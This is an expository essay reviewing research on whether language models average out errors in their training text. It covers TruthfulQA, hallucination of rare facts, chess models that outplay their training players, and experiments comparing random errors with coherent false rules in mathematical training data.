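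In text, a question such as "How long is a goldfish's memory?" corresponds to a photograph, and the answers that different documents give correspond to its labels. If $n_j$ of the $N$ documents that address the question give answer $j$, the noisy posterior probability of that answer is $n_j/N$. Few documents use the same words, so the model has to pool similar passages, as image networks pool similar pictures.

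### Four predictions

Scattered mistakes should vanish from the most probable answer, provided the true answer is more common than any single wrong one.

If a misconception appears more often than the truth in the training text, adding more text of the same kind should not stop a model from learning it. Ten times as many documents would multiply every $n_j$ by ten and leave the shares unchanged.

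Sampling at temperature 1 should return errors at about their rate in the text, $1 - n_{\text{true}}/N$, whether the errors are scattered or shared.

A fact that appears in only one or two documents should get no benefit from averaging. Suppose each document is right 80% of the time, no two make the same mistake, and ties are broken at random. The most common answer is then right 80% of the time with one document. With two it is still 80%, because when they disagree, nothing shows which is right. With three it is 93%.

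Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, provide real counts for a scattered error. They examined 4,300 citations of a famous physics paper from 1973 and found 196 with a misprint. There were 45 different misprints, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The table sets these counts beside invented ones for the belief that a goldfish's memory lasts three seconds:

| | Citation of the physics paper | Goldfish's memory (invented counts) |
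|---|---|---|
| Documents | 4,300 | 1,000 |
| Right answer | 4,104 | 300 |
| Most common wrong answer | 78 | 600 |
| Other wrong answers, scattered | 118 | 100 |
| Error rate at temperature 1 | 4.6% | 70% |
| Error rate at temperature 0.5 | Under 0.1% | 80% |
| Error rate near temperature 0 | 0% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature removes the misprints but makes the misconception more frequent.

### How often do documents share their mistakes?

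The misprints were not independent. Two people are very unlikely to make the same typing error in a page number by chance, so Simkin and Roychowdhury conclude that the 151 repeats were copied from other people's papers. They estimate that only about a fifth of the citing authors had consulted the original. Copying more than quadrupled the number of misprints, but the correct reference remained by far the most common.

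Copying can do more damage when the sources are fewer and less accurate. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) compared 38 websites that reported flight times and gates in 2011. The sites were right 80% of the time on average, and about 12 of them covered each item. If their errors had been independent, a majority of 11 such sites would have been right about 99% of the time. But the most common value was right only 86.4% of the time.

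Sixteen of the sites belonged to five groups that shared data, and the four sites in one group were right only 53% of the time. When Li and colleagues kept one site from each group, the accuracy of the most common value rose to 92.7%. The remaining errors must have other causes. For instance, some sites counted a flight as departed at takeoff and others when it left the gate, so sites could agree on a wrong value without copying. These sites were databases, and prose is harder to check in this way.

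Training collections contain a lot of repeated text. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found 139 million documents with at least one exact duplicate in The Pile, a widely used collection whose makers deliberately repeated some sources. *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on building a language model, lists ordinary reasons for repetition on the web: people repost well-regarded articles, sites reuse templates, and crawlers save the same page more than once. Developers often remove duplicates so that a reposted article counts only once, which helps if the article is wrong but hurts if it is right. Removing duplicates also leaves in every document that makes the same claim in different words, which is how most misconceptions spread.

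This evidence rules out treating a thousand web documents as a thousand independent votes, but it doesn't give an overall correlation for their errors.

### TruthfulQA

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, built a test around the second prediction. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely under the distribution of the training text. Larger models imitate that text better, so they should give such answers more often and score worse on the test.

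The test has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories, which the researchers expected some people to answer falsely. They tried out an initial set on the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, and dropped questions that it consistently answered correctly. This left 437, to which they added 380 without trying them on the model. The models answered at temperature 0, and the researchers judged the answers. A person with internet access gave true answers to 94% of the questions in a sample. GPT-3 did far worse, and its largest version did worst:

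| GPT-3 version (number of weights) | True | True and informative | True but uninformative | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 58.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 19.3% | 12.6% | 67.0% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 19.3% | 4.3% | 76.2% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% | 2.2% | 79.4% |

Larger models scored lower on truthfulness, but an answer counted as true if it avoided stating a falsehood, so even "I have no comment" passed. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model answered that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The small models' whole advantage came from uninformative answers like the smallest model's. Larger models gave slightly more answers that were both true and informative, but they also repeated many more popular falsehoods, as the theory predicts.

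Several checks suggest that larger models did not do worse merely because the filtering selected questions that happened to confuse the largest GPT-3. The GPT-Neo/J models also did worse as they got larger, although Lin and colleagues had not filtered the questions against them. Paraphrasing the questions made little difference. When the researchers changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. For example, GPT-3 wrongly answered that fortune cookies came from China, but correctly answered that chocolate chip cookies came from the United States. On the original questions, larger models also did worse at temperature 1.

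Lin and colleagues did not count how often each answer appeared in the training text. They inferred that the false answers were common there because those answers are common among people. The results fit the prediction but don't show that the false answer was the most common one for any particular question.

### Why later scores are hard to interpret

In several later model families, truthfulness increased with size again among the largest versions. One of these families, DeepMind's Gopher, was trained on text filtered more heavily for quality, which is compatible with the theory because filtering changes which answers are common. Larger versions of an Anthropic model were more truthful only after extra training to behave as if they had been told to be helpful, honest and harmless. Without that training, they became less truthful with size, as GPT-3 had.

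Most models in use have had post-training, which adjusts a pretrained "base" model with examples of good answers or with rewards. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that this reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Because post-training adds new labels from a different source, a high score afterwards doesn't show that pretraining averaged out the errors. Post-training also affects the prediction about temperature 1, because the model is no longer trained to reproduce the distribution of the text.

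A small amount of such training can raise the score a lot. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) trained the model Alpaca on true answers to most of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the rest. Human judges rated 31.7% of its answers true before this training and 58.0% after it. The test questions concerned other facts, so the model can't just have learned the answers. Joshi and colleagues argue that it learned to answer as a truthful author would. They also note that "no" is often the right answer on TruthfulQA, so a model could improve by learning to answer "no" more often. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthfulness rose only from 54.2% to 59.4%, well within the margin of error.

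Differences in procedure add to the difficulty. Lin and colleagues intended models to see no examples from the test, but *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) put five in each prompt. The questions and answers have also been public since 2021, so later models may have trained on them. A test without these problems would need a base model and a count of how often the answers appear in its training text.

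### Facts that appear only once

Averaging works only for facts that are repeated often, and many facts rarely are. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, showed that rare facts cause errors even if every training document is correct. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that nobody can work out from other facts.

The argument starts from an estimate that Alan Turing devised. If 20% of the birthday statements in a sample concern a person who appears only once, then about 20% of further statements will concern people missing from the sample. A model that imitates the text well will state birthdays for these missing people about as often as the text does. It has no information about their birthdays, so it spreads its probability over all 365 dates, and nearly every date it gives is wrong. Most of the predicted errors are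 therefore about people missing from the sample, and the people who appear once are used to estimate how common those errors will be.

Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". Let $s$ be the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. With at least 99% probability, a base model's error rate is at least

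$$s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $E$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and how often things occur in the text. For birthdays $E$ is 364. With $s$ at 20%, 100 million examples and no miscalibration, the error rate is at least 18%.

Despite the bound, a model could avoid such errors by declining to answer, which post-training can teach it to do, but it would then imitate the text less well. The theory also does not explain every invented fact. Kalai and Vempala point out that most published articles are mentioned many times, so the theory does not explain why models have invented references.

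When a model is missing a fact, its wrong answers tend to vary. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different wrong dates. Asking again can therefore expose a guess, whereas a model that has learned a misconception tends to repeat it. But guesses about rare facts are not purely random. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that 20% to 40% of models' wrong answers named something that appeared together with the subject of the question more often than the right answer did, which would rarely happen by chance. It also found that 40% to 70% named something more popular than the right answer, but this is weaker evidence because random guesses might do so about half the time.

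### Where the analogy breaks down

Annotators labeling a photograph all see the same input, but when a question appears in a text, the input also includes the context around it. The most common answer may differ between an astrology forum and a medical textbook, and a model can learn both. When Lin and colleagues put a conspiracy theorist's answers to other questions before each question, the largest GPT-3's share of true answers fell from 20.4% to 12.5%. Instructions to avoid common myths, and to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, raised the share from 20.4% to 58.1%. Most of that gain came from declining to answer, since only 21.4% of the answers were both true and informative. A model may also use context to estimate which sources are reliable.

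Wording also matters. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found that models recognise a fact more readily when the sentence goes from a frequently mentioned thing to a rarely mentioned one than the reverse. The number of wordings can matter too. A misconception often has one catchy form, such as "three seconds" for a goldfish's memory, while correct documents might use "months", "at least five months" or "longer than people think". A model that picks the most probable token at each step could then return the misconception even if most documents reject it.

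Documents do not always state what their authors believe, either. GPT-3's answer that broomsticks can be used for flying would be correct in many stories. People who know that a belief is false may also write about it more than those who hold it. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) tested beliefs such as the idea that people are either left-brained or right-brained, and found that language models accepted them less than people do. This may be partly because online text contains rebuttals of these myths as well as the myths themselves, but post-training may be another reason.

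The largest difference between human text and noisy labels is probably that facts in text bear on one another. The label-noise argument treats each question separately, but a claim that goldfish forget everything within seconds conflicts with accounts of goldfish that learn to recognise whoever feeds them. A model could therefore learn the truth even where a misconception is the more common answer, if enough other text contradicts it. Testing this requires control over the training text. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) achieved this by training models on mathematical problems with contradictory solutions.

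## Can a model trained by imitation outperform every author it imitates?

If scattered errors cancel, a language model should make fewer mistakes than its average author, but beating the best author is harder. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, distinguishes several standards. A model might be more accurate than the average person, than the single best person, or than whoever answers each question best. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, call beating the single best person "transcendence".

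Suppose $k$ experts produce the training data. For each input $x$, such as a chess position, an expert picked at random gives an answer $y$, and expert $i$ gives it with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. With unlimited data, a model trained on cross-entropy learns the average of these probabilities:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x).$$

Every answer earns a reward, and $R(f)$ is the average reward of an expert or model over the test inputs. The model transcends its experts if its reward is greater than $\max_i R(f_i)$. At temperature 1 this can't happen, because the model's reward is the average of theirs:

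$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

A lower temperature removes this limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model beats the best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if its most probable answers beat that expert.

### A vote among three players

Three chess players face the same position. They find the best move 45%, 40% and 35% of the time, and otherwise each plays a favourite blunder. If the three blunders are different, the mixture gives the best move 40% and the blunders about 18%, 20% and 22%. The table shows how often a model that has learned the mixture plays the best move:

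| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different blunders | 40% | 57% | 100% |
| The first two players share a blunder | 40% | 45% | 100% |
| All three share a blunder | 40% | 31% | 0% |

In the first row, the model outperforms the best player once the temperature falls below about 0.77. Yet every player's most likely move in this position is a blunder, so a vote that counted only those moves would never select the best one. Zhang and colleagues call low-temperature sampling a majority vote, but each player's vote is split among several moves.

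The model's most probable answer is provably right in two simple cases. In one, a single expert answers correctly except when choosing at random, which is the same as adding random labels to correct ones. In the other, each expert knows one part of the subject and guesses uniformly at random elsewhere. With ten such experts and a position that allows 30 moves, the one who knows the best move raises its probability to 13%, compared with 3% for every other move. If the other nine instead preferred a particular wrong move to the best one by more than about 11 percentage points, that wrong move would become the most probable.

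### Chess models that outplay their training data

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory with games played on the chess site Lichess in 2023. They trained networks with 50 million weights on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each network learned to predict the text of a game one character at a time, without seeing the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers rated the networks by having them play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

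At a temperature of 0.001, the network trained on players rated up to 1000 and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither outperformed the best players in its training data. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't outperform the best players in its training data at any temperature.

The improvement came mostly from a minority of positions. Zhang and colleagues took about 3,800 moves that the 1000 network had played at the lowest temperature and compared each with 100 moves sampled at temperature 1 in the same position. By Stockfish's estimate, the lower temperature raised the average chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%, with gains of more than five points in some positions. The network's most probable move matched Stockfish's first choice only 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6% at temperature 1, but a player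 can gain a lot by avoiding a few serious blunders.

The experiment doesn't show whether the cancelled errors came from differences between players or from inconsistency within each player. A player rated 1000 may see a threat in one game and miss it in the next, and a model of that one player could outperform the player by removing those lapses.

The same effect appeared in an earlier chess project. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues describe nine networks that each imitate players at one rating level. They report that each network plays above the level it imitates, and they compare the one trained on 1100-rated players to a "committee" whose members average out their idiosyncratic mistakes. That network still makes many human-like blunders. When a person makes a terrible blunder, Maia predicts the exact move more than a quarter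 of the time, which means that many blunders are not idiosyncratic.

### Why did the 1500 network fall short?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of diversity in the data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, while a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble an erratic 2000-rated one. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a general reason to expect this: there are many more ways to do a task moderately well than optimally.

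To test the explanation, Zhang and colleagues measured how widely players' moves varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. They divided the entropy of the moves by its maximum, so the result is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. As they had predicted, the average was highest in games of players rated up to 1000 and lowest in games of players rated up to 1500.

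This evidence is fairly weak, because it compares only three overlapping datasets. Most middlegame positions occur just once, so the measure leaves out much of the game. Entropy also falls when players make fewer mistakes, whether or not the remaining mistakes are shared. A separate simulation varied diversity directly. Five artificial experts sorted points into ten classes, each using a differently distorted version of the correct rule. A model trained on their labels beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. However, larger distortions also make the experts less accurate, which leaves more room for improvement.

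Another possible explanation is that networks of this kind have trouble playing much better than 1500, whatever their training data, because they choose moves without searching ahead and stronger play depends more on calculation. Ratings on undated Lichess profile pages also suggest this. The Maia network trained on 1100-rated players has a blitz rating of 1459, while the one trained on 1900-rated players has only 1611. These ratings are a rough guide because they come from games against whoever chose to play the bots.

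In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a network four times as large on about a billion games by players rated at least 1800. When it played its highest-scoring legal move, its rating against Stockfish was 1837. Further training on games by players rated at least 2200 raised this only to 1890. The Stockfish and Lichess ratings use different scales, so the numbers don't show exactly how far the network fell short of its players. Badanin cites Zhang and colleagues' finding but doesn't test it. An experiment could separate the two explanations by holding the players' skill constant and varying only how much their errors overlapped.

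### A hundred experts who each know a fifth of the facts

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in which they controlled what every source knew. They distinguish three ways a model can outperform its best source. In denoising, the sources make different mistakes about the same questions, and the mistakes cancel out. In selection, sources who know a subject give most of the answers to questions about it. In generalisation, the model combines facts from several sources to answer a question none of them could answer alone.

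The researchers took a network of facts based on Wikidata, an online database, and replaced its people, places and things with fictional ones, so that the facts could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. The network had about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts. Each simulated expert had its own version, in which a program had made some facts wrong by replacing one of the two entities with another of the same type, such as one country with another. The experts wrote paragraphs of simple sentences about randomly chosen entities. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-2 on these paragraphs and tested whether it could complete the true facts.

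In the denoising experiment, every expert knew the same share of the facts and wrote about all subjects equally. With 100 experts who each knew 20%, GPT-2 completed over 80% of the facts correctly when it returned its most probable answer. When sampled at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

The number of experts matters because each expert has one fixed belief about each fact, no matter how many paragraphs they write. If all wrong beliefs about a fact differ and ties are broken at random, a vote among three experts who each know 20% of the facts will be right 23% of the time. A vote among ten such experts will be right 65% of the time, and a vote among 100 will almost always be right.

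### Experts who write about what they know

Selection can beat every expert even at temperature 1. The proof that this is impossible assumed that all experts answer every kind of question equally often, and real authors don't. Say a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time on their own subject and 50% of the time on the other's. On a test divided equally between the subjects, each scores 70%. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that samples from the mixture is right

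$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 82\%$$

of the time. Abreu and colleagues prove that with two experts, $a$ and $b$, a model can beat both at temperature 1 only if

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)\bigr] > 0,$$

where $r_a$ is expert $a$'s expected reward on a question and $g_a$ is the probability that text about it comes from $a$. In other words, the expert who is better on a question must also tend to write more about it.

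The same tendency can outweigh a shared misconception. Suppose nine people share a mistake about a point of law, and one lawyer knows the right answer. If each of them writes one document, the mistake appears in nine of the ten. If the lawyer writes twenty, the right answer appears in 20 of the 29. But a model that learns to answer questions about insects like an entomologist also learns to answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. Cunningham warns that mistakes can outnumber right answers on subjects where the people who write the most are the least accurate, such as conspiracy theories.

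To test selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the invented facts into 5,000 clusters and varied how much each expert knew about each cluster. An expert who knew a share $s$ of a cluster wrote down each belief about it with probability $\alpha s + (1-\alpha)$. Experts never wrote about clusters they knew nothing about when $\alpha = 1$, but wrote down 20% of their beliefs about such clusters when $\alpha = 0.8$. Even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts, the model became nearly perfect with enough experts and a high enough $\alpha$. Accuracy rose steadily as $\alpha$ increased from 0.8 to 1.

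Abreu and colleagues present selection as the remedy for shared misconceptions, but their experiment doesn't test this, because the program still drew each expert's errors separately. Shared errors would require a higher $\alpha$. If 10% of experts know a fact and the rest all believe the same falsehood, the truth is the more common answer only when $\alpha$ is above about 0.89. If 1% know it, $\alpha$ has to be above about 0.99.

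### Questions that no expert can answer

Neither denoising nor selection gives a model an answer that none of its sources had. Zhang and colleagues say that their chess networks' improvement is not evidence that such models can find solutions beyond those of human experts. Generalisation would meet Cunningham's strictest standard, because the model would give a correct answer that nobody who wrote its training text knew.

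Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that join two facts, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film received. One expert knew who wrote the film, and another knew which award that person received. Each expert now knew a single cluster of facts and wrote nothing false. The training text included paragraphs of single facts, along with 80,000 sentences that joined two facts known to the same expert, which showed the model how such questions work. Because this task was harder, the researchers used a larger model, the one-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2.

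| Method | Accuracy on questions that join two experts' facts |
|---|---|
| Baseline using simple word statistics | 20% |
| Ordinary training | 34% |
| More varied wording | 37% |
| Naming the intermediate entity first | Over 60% |

The model could recall nearly all the individual facts, so the difficulty was in combining them. Naming the screenwriter before the award helped because it split one hard question into two easy ones, each of which some expert could answer. Abreu and colleagues point out that this reduces generalisation to selection.

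Their theory predicts that a model will combine facts when that is the simpler solution. A model can store every two-fact answer separately, or it can store the single facts and learn one rule for joining them. The second option takes less storage once the two-fact examples outnumber the single facts by enough to offset the storage the rule itself needs. Here the model was trained on 80,000 two-fact examples and about 54,500 single facts, yet it answered only about a third of the new questions without the intermediate step. Either the rule takes a lot of storage in such a model, or training doesn't favour the simpler solution as strongly as the theory assumes.

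### When the authors' errors are not independent

The theorem about low temperatures requires only that the most probable answers score higher than the best expert does. Independent errors are one way to meet this condition, but not the only way. Abreu and colleagues designed their experiments so that errors would be independent. Zhang and colleagues used chess games and relied on whatever independence the players' mistakes happened to have.

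The benefit of combining several models' answers depends heavily on whether the models make different errors. The 15 models that took the Colombian law test tended to choose the same wrong option, and their combined vote was less accurate than the best single model. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), two trained methods of combining forecasts beat every individual model and the standard combining methods on 94 questions whose outcomes came after the models' training data ended. The benefit came from differences in the models' patterns of error. But these methods learn from known outcomes how to combine the forecasts, and lowering the temperature adds no such information. A prediction market still outperformed every individual model, by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6.

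Chess players share many of their blunders. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a network that predicts people's moves at whatever rating the user specifies. The researchers collected over a million positions in which Maia-2's most probable move is a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at high ratings. If these predictions are right, a vote among the lowest-rated players would choose the blunder in each of these positions. The researchers selected the positions for this pattern, so the total doesn't show how often such shared blunders occur in ordinary games.

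Maia-2 seems to keep much of the information it needs to find the better move even when it imitates weak players. Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal state. The classifiers were about 96% accurate at every rating setting. Retraining only the network's final layer raised its share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%. However, the retraining used the best moves as labels, and Maia-2 had already trained on strong players' games, which may be the source of this information. A network trained only on weak players' games would have had neither advantage.

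## Which falsehoods survive when a training corpus contradicts itself?

Abreu and colleagues' simulated experts made their mistakes independently, so a model could average them out. Krestnikov trained models on mathematical text that solved the same problems both correctly and incorrectly, and compared scattered errors like these with errors that all followed one rule. The two kinds of error were equally common and had the same format, so any difference in what the models learned should come from the structure of the errors.

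### Two solutions to every problem

The main training texts each contain 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Every problem appears twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. For example, the correct answer to "Expand and simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x" is 2x + 15. A random error gets a step wrong in an arbitrary way and might give 2x + 11. A coherent falsehood comes from one false rule that the text applies to every problem of the same type. If the rule is to multiply only the first term in a bracket, 3 × (2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5 and the answer becomes 2x + 5.

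Krestnikov trained four sizes of model from scratch, with 3.5 million to 86 million weights, and repeated each training run from four random starting points. Later experiments used models with up to 3.08 billion weights. Krestnikov gave each trained model a problem and computed the probability that it would write the right solution and the probability of each wrong one.

### Why comparing with one wrong answer misleads

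The usual test compares the right solution with a single wrong one. Pair accuracy is the share of such comparisons in which the model rates the right solution as more likely. This is a fair test when a problem has only one possible wrong answer. When there are many, the right answer can win merely because the wrong answers divide their probability among themselves. Suppose a model has no preference for truth and gives half its probability to the right answer:

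| | One possible wrong answer | Ten possible wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of each wrong answer | 50% | 5% |
| Right answer against one wrong answer | Tie | Right answer wins every time |
| Right answer's share of the total | 50% | 50% |

With ten wrong answers, pair accuracy is 100%, although half of the model's sampled answers would be wrong.

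Krestnikov fixed this by adding up all the wrong answers. The program that made the errors could produce only a limited number for each problem, 12 on average in the main text, so it was possible to list them all and compute

$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{right}) + \sum_i P(\text{wrong}_i)}.$$

A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores exactly 50%, whether it has memorised the particular error it saw for each problem or spreads its probability over all possible errors.

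High pair accuracy is still informative, because a right answer that is more probable than each wrong answer is the most probable answer overall. The summed share measures whether training favours the truth more than its frequency in the text would explain.

### Random errors against one false rule

The table gives the results for problems in the training text:

| Weights | Random errors: pair accuracy | Random errors: summed share | One false rule: summed share |
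|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

At 86 million weights, the model assigned the right solutions an average of 59.0% of the probability when the errors were random, 9 points above the 50% baseline. Pair accuracy was 37 points above the baseline. Part of the difference arises because pair accuracy counts wins, while the other measure averages probabilities. But the average share also rose to 77.6% when Krestnikov counted only the one wrong solution that the text contained. Using a single wrong answer therefore made the preference for truth look three to four times as large.

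With one false rule, the models showed no preference for the truth at any size. Each problem then has only one wrong answer, so the errors aren't split among several. The models favored the true solution in slightly under 50% of problems, mainly because the false solutions were about half a character shorter on average, and every extra character lowers a solution's probability. When Krestnikov counted only problems whose two solutions had the same length, the largest model favored the true one in 49.3%.

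The smaller models' low shares for random errors may reflect imprecision rather than a bias toward falsehoods. Krestnikov also trained models on a similar text that contained no errors. The largest gave the right solutions 99.7% of the summed probability, but the smallest gave them only 64.1% and put the rest on wrong solutions it had never seen. A slight bias toward truth would not be detectable in a model that imprecise.

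In a second text, each problem had only one solution, either right or wrong. This text gave almost the same result as the first at 86 million weights, with 59.4% for random errors and 50.1% for one false rule. The preference for truth on this text already appeared at 12 million weights, with a share of 57.6%.

The extra 9 points are more than the theory of noisy labels predicts, since a model that had learned the noisy posterior exactly would score 50%. They may arise because networks tend to learn shared rules before individual exceptions, but the experiment doesn't test this. Krestnikov also acknowledges that the measure could be biased in models trained on contradictions. For example, a model might put some of its probability on wrong solutions that the error program can't produce. The measure leaves those out, which raises the right answer's share. If they took 15% of the total probability,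 a model that split its probability equally between right and wrong solutions would score about 59%.

### What the models write

Krestnikov also had the models solve 500 test problems by writing the most probable character at each step, and checked the answers with algebra software. Models trained with random errors solved more problems at every size:

| Weights | Trained with random errors | Trained with one false rule |
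|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 31.1% | 20.8% |
| 12 million | 46.7% | 31.7% |
| 26 million | 50.5% | 36.1% |
| 86 million | 52.8% | 35.5% |

None of the models solved a multi-step arithmetic problem. On the other three types of problem, the 86-million-weight models averaged about 70% accuracy when the training errors were random and 47% when they followed one false rule. These results are close to the theory, which predicts 50% accuracy when a single wrong answer is as common as the right one, and a right answer wherever the model can find it when the wrong answers are scattered.

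The gap already appears at 3.5 million weights, where the summed share showed no sign of a preference for truth. Scattered errors can therefore help a model that returns its top answer, even if training does not favor truth.

### When wrong solutions are the majority

If one false rule supplies most of the solutions, the model follows it. Krestnikov varied the mixture for the smallest model. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one wrong answer:

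| Share of solutions that follow the false rule | Pairs in which the model prefers the false solution |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.8% |
| 60% | 72.2% |
| 70% | 85.3% |
| 80% | 90.4% |

A model that had learned the mixture perfectly would favour the false solution in every pair once false solutions made up more than half of the mixture. The real model was less consistent, but it favoured the false rule on most problems even when false solutions had only a modest majority.

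Random errors in the majority did much less harm. In another test at 86 million weights, Krestnikov gave each problem one right solution and up to four different wrong ones:

| Wrong solutions per right one | Score for reproducing frequencies | Right solution's summed share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

The first row is lower than 59.0% because this test used a broader set of problems. The right solution kept its advantage even when four out of five solutions were wrong. Part of the apparent growth in that advantage comes from differences in solution length. Among problems whose solutions all had the same length, the advantage over the baseline was 7.3, 7.6 and 11.4 points. Each row had only two training runs, and Krestnikov concludes only that the advantage doesn't shrink as the number of wrong solutions grows.

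### Compression as an explanation

The word "compression" in the paper's title refers to an idea about why a model might favor true answers over false ones. Predicting text and compressing it are mathematically equivalent, because predictable text has a shorter code. True solutions all follow from a few rules that a model can store once, whereas random errors follow no rule and have to be stored one by one. A single false rule is about as compact as the true one, so compression does not favor either. On this account, the more complicated a false system is, the more strongly the model should favor the truth.

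The first version of the paper offered its central experiment as evidence for this graded effect. Each type of problem had several false rules, and one was chosen at random for each problem. Going from one false rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47% to 79%. Krestnikov originally attributed this rise to the model having to store which rule applied to which problem. But the summed share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. With ten rules, pair accuracy reached 90.1% while the summed share fell to 38.7%. Pair accuracy rose because the wrong answers were split among more rules.

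Another experiment kept a single false rule and made it longer. The rule multiplied two numbers and then added an offset from a table, which had 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. Which entry applied depended on the first number. The right solutions' shares at 86 million weights were:

| Entries in the table | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the wrong solution in the text | 55.6% | 60.7% | 67.2% | 71.8% |
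| Against every wrong solution the table allows | 55.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% | 51.3% |

The second row shows no increase, although the first appears to support the compression account strongly. A model that hasn't fully learned a long table spreads its probability over the table's other entries. Comparing the truth with a single wrong solution counts this uncertainty in favour of the truth.

Krestnikov has withdrawn three claims from the first version: that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the false system, that models of every size prefer truth to random errors, and that models slightly favour a coherent false rule over the truth. This last preference turned out to be an effect of solution length. Compression still motivates the experiments, but they don't measure it as a mechanism.

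### A pattern that the model can learn

If complexity doesn't decide which falsehoods survive, predictability might. Krestnikov tested this by keeping the same list of possible wrong answers, about 17 per problem, and changing how the training text chose among them. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten offsets to add to the product. For a number ending in 2, the rule might always add 5, so the answer to 12 × 7 would be 89 instead of 84. Harder versions used the sum of the last digits of two or three numbers. In another version, the choice depended on all the numbers in the problem, and the models never learned to predict it.

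These tests used problems that the models hadn't seen in training. The shares for a model with 474 million weights were:

| How the text chose its wrong answer | Right answer's summed share |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.9% |
| From all the numbers (never learned) | 54.8% |
| From the last digits of three numbers | 48.8% |
| From the last digits of two numbers | 49.2% |
| From the last digit of one number | 43.4% |
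| No wrong answers in the text | 97.2% |

A fixed rule that the model couldn't learn had the same effect as random choice. This agrees with the pink-pixel experiment on image networks, in which the same errors were systematic for one network and close to random for another. The contrast between random errors and the easiest pattern held in models with up to 3.08 billion weights, where the shares were 56.6% and 43.7% respectively.

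The model had only partly learned the false rule. The right answer had 43.4% of the total probability, the wrong answer selected by the rule had roughly a quarter, and the other wrong answers had roughly a third. When only the right answer and the selected one are compared, the right answer had 65.1%. Its low share of the total could mean that probability moved towards the false system, or that the model was less certain how to multiply. Krestnikov can't tell these apart, because the saved results contain only ratios of probabilities. The texts also contained different problems, so some may have been easier to learn from than others.

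On new problems, the advantage over random errors appeared only in the larger models. The 86-million-weight model scored 45.5%, though the measurement may have been too imprecise to detect a small preference. The models that clearly exceeded 50% also had a newer design, Qwen3. An older-design model with 413 million weights scored 51.2%, compared with 56.8% for a Qwen3 model of almost the same size, so design may matter as well as size.

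### The false rule that lost

Models did give the truth more probability than one coherent falsehood, the shortest rule in the table experiment. This rule added the same offset to the first product in every problem and left the rest of the working correct. The right solution had 62.6% of the probability in the model with 3.5 million weights and 55.6% in the model with 86 million. Each problem had a single wrong answer of nearly the same length as the right one, so neither length nor the splitting of probability among several wrong answers explains the result.

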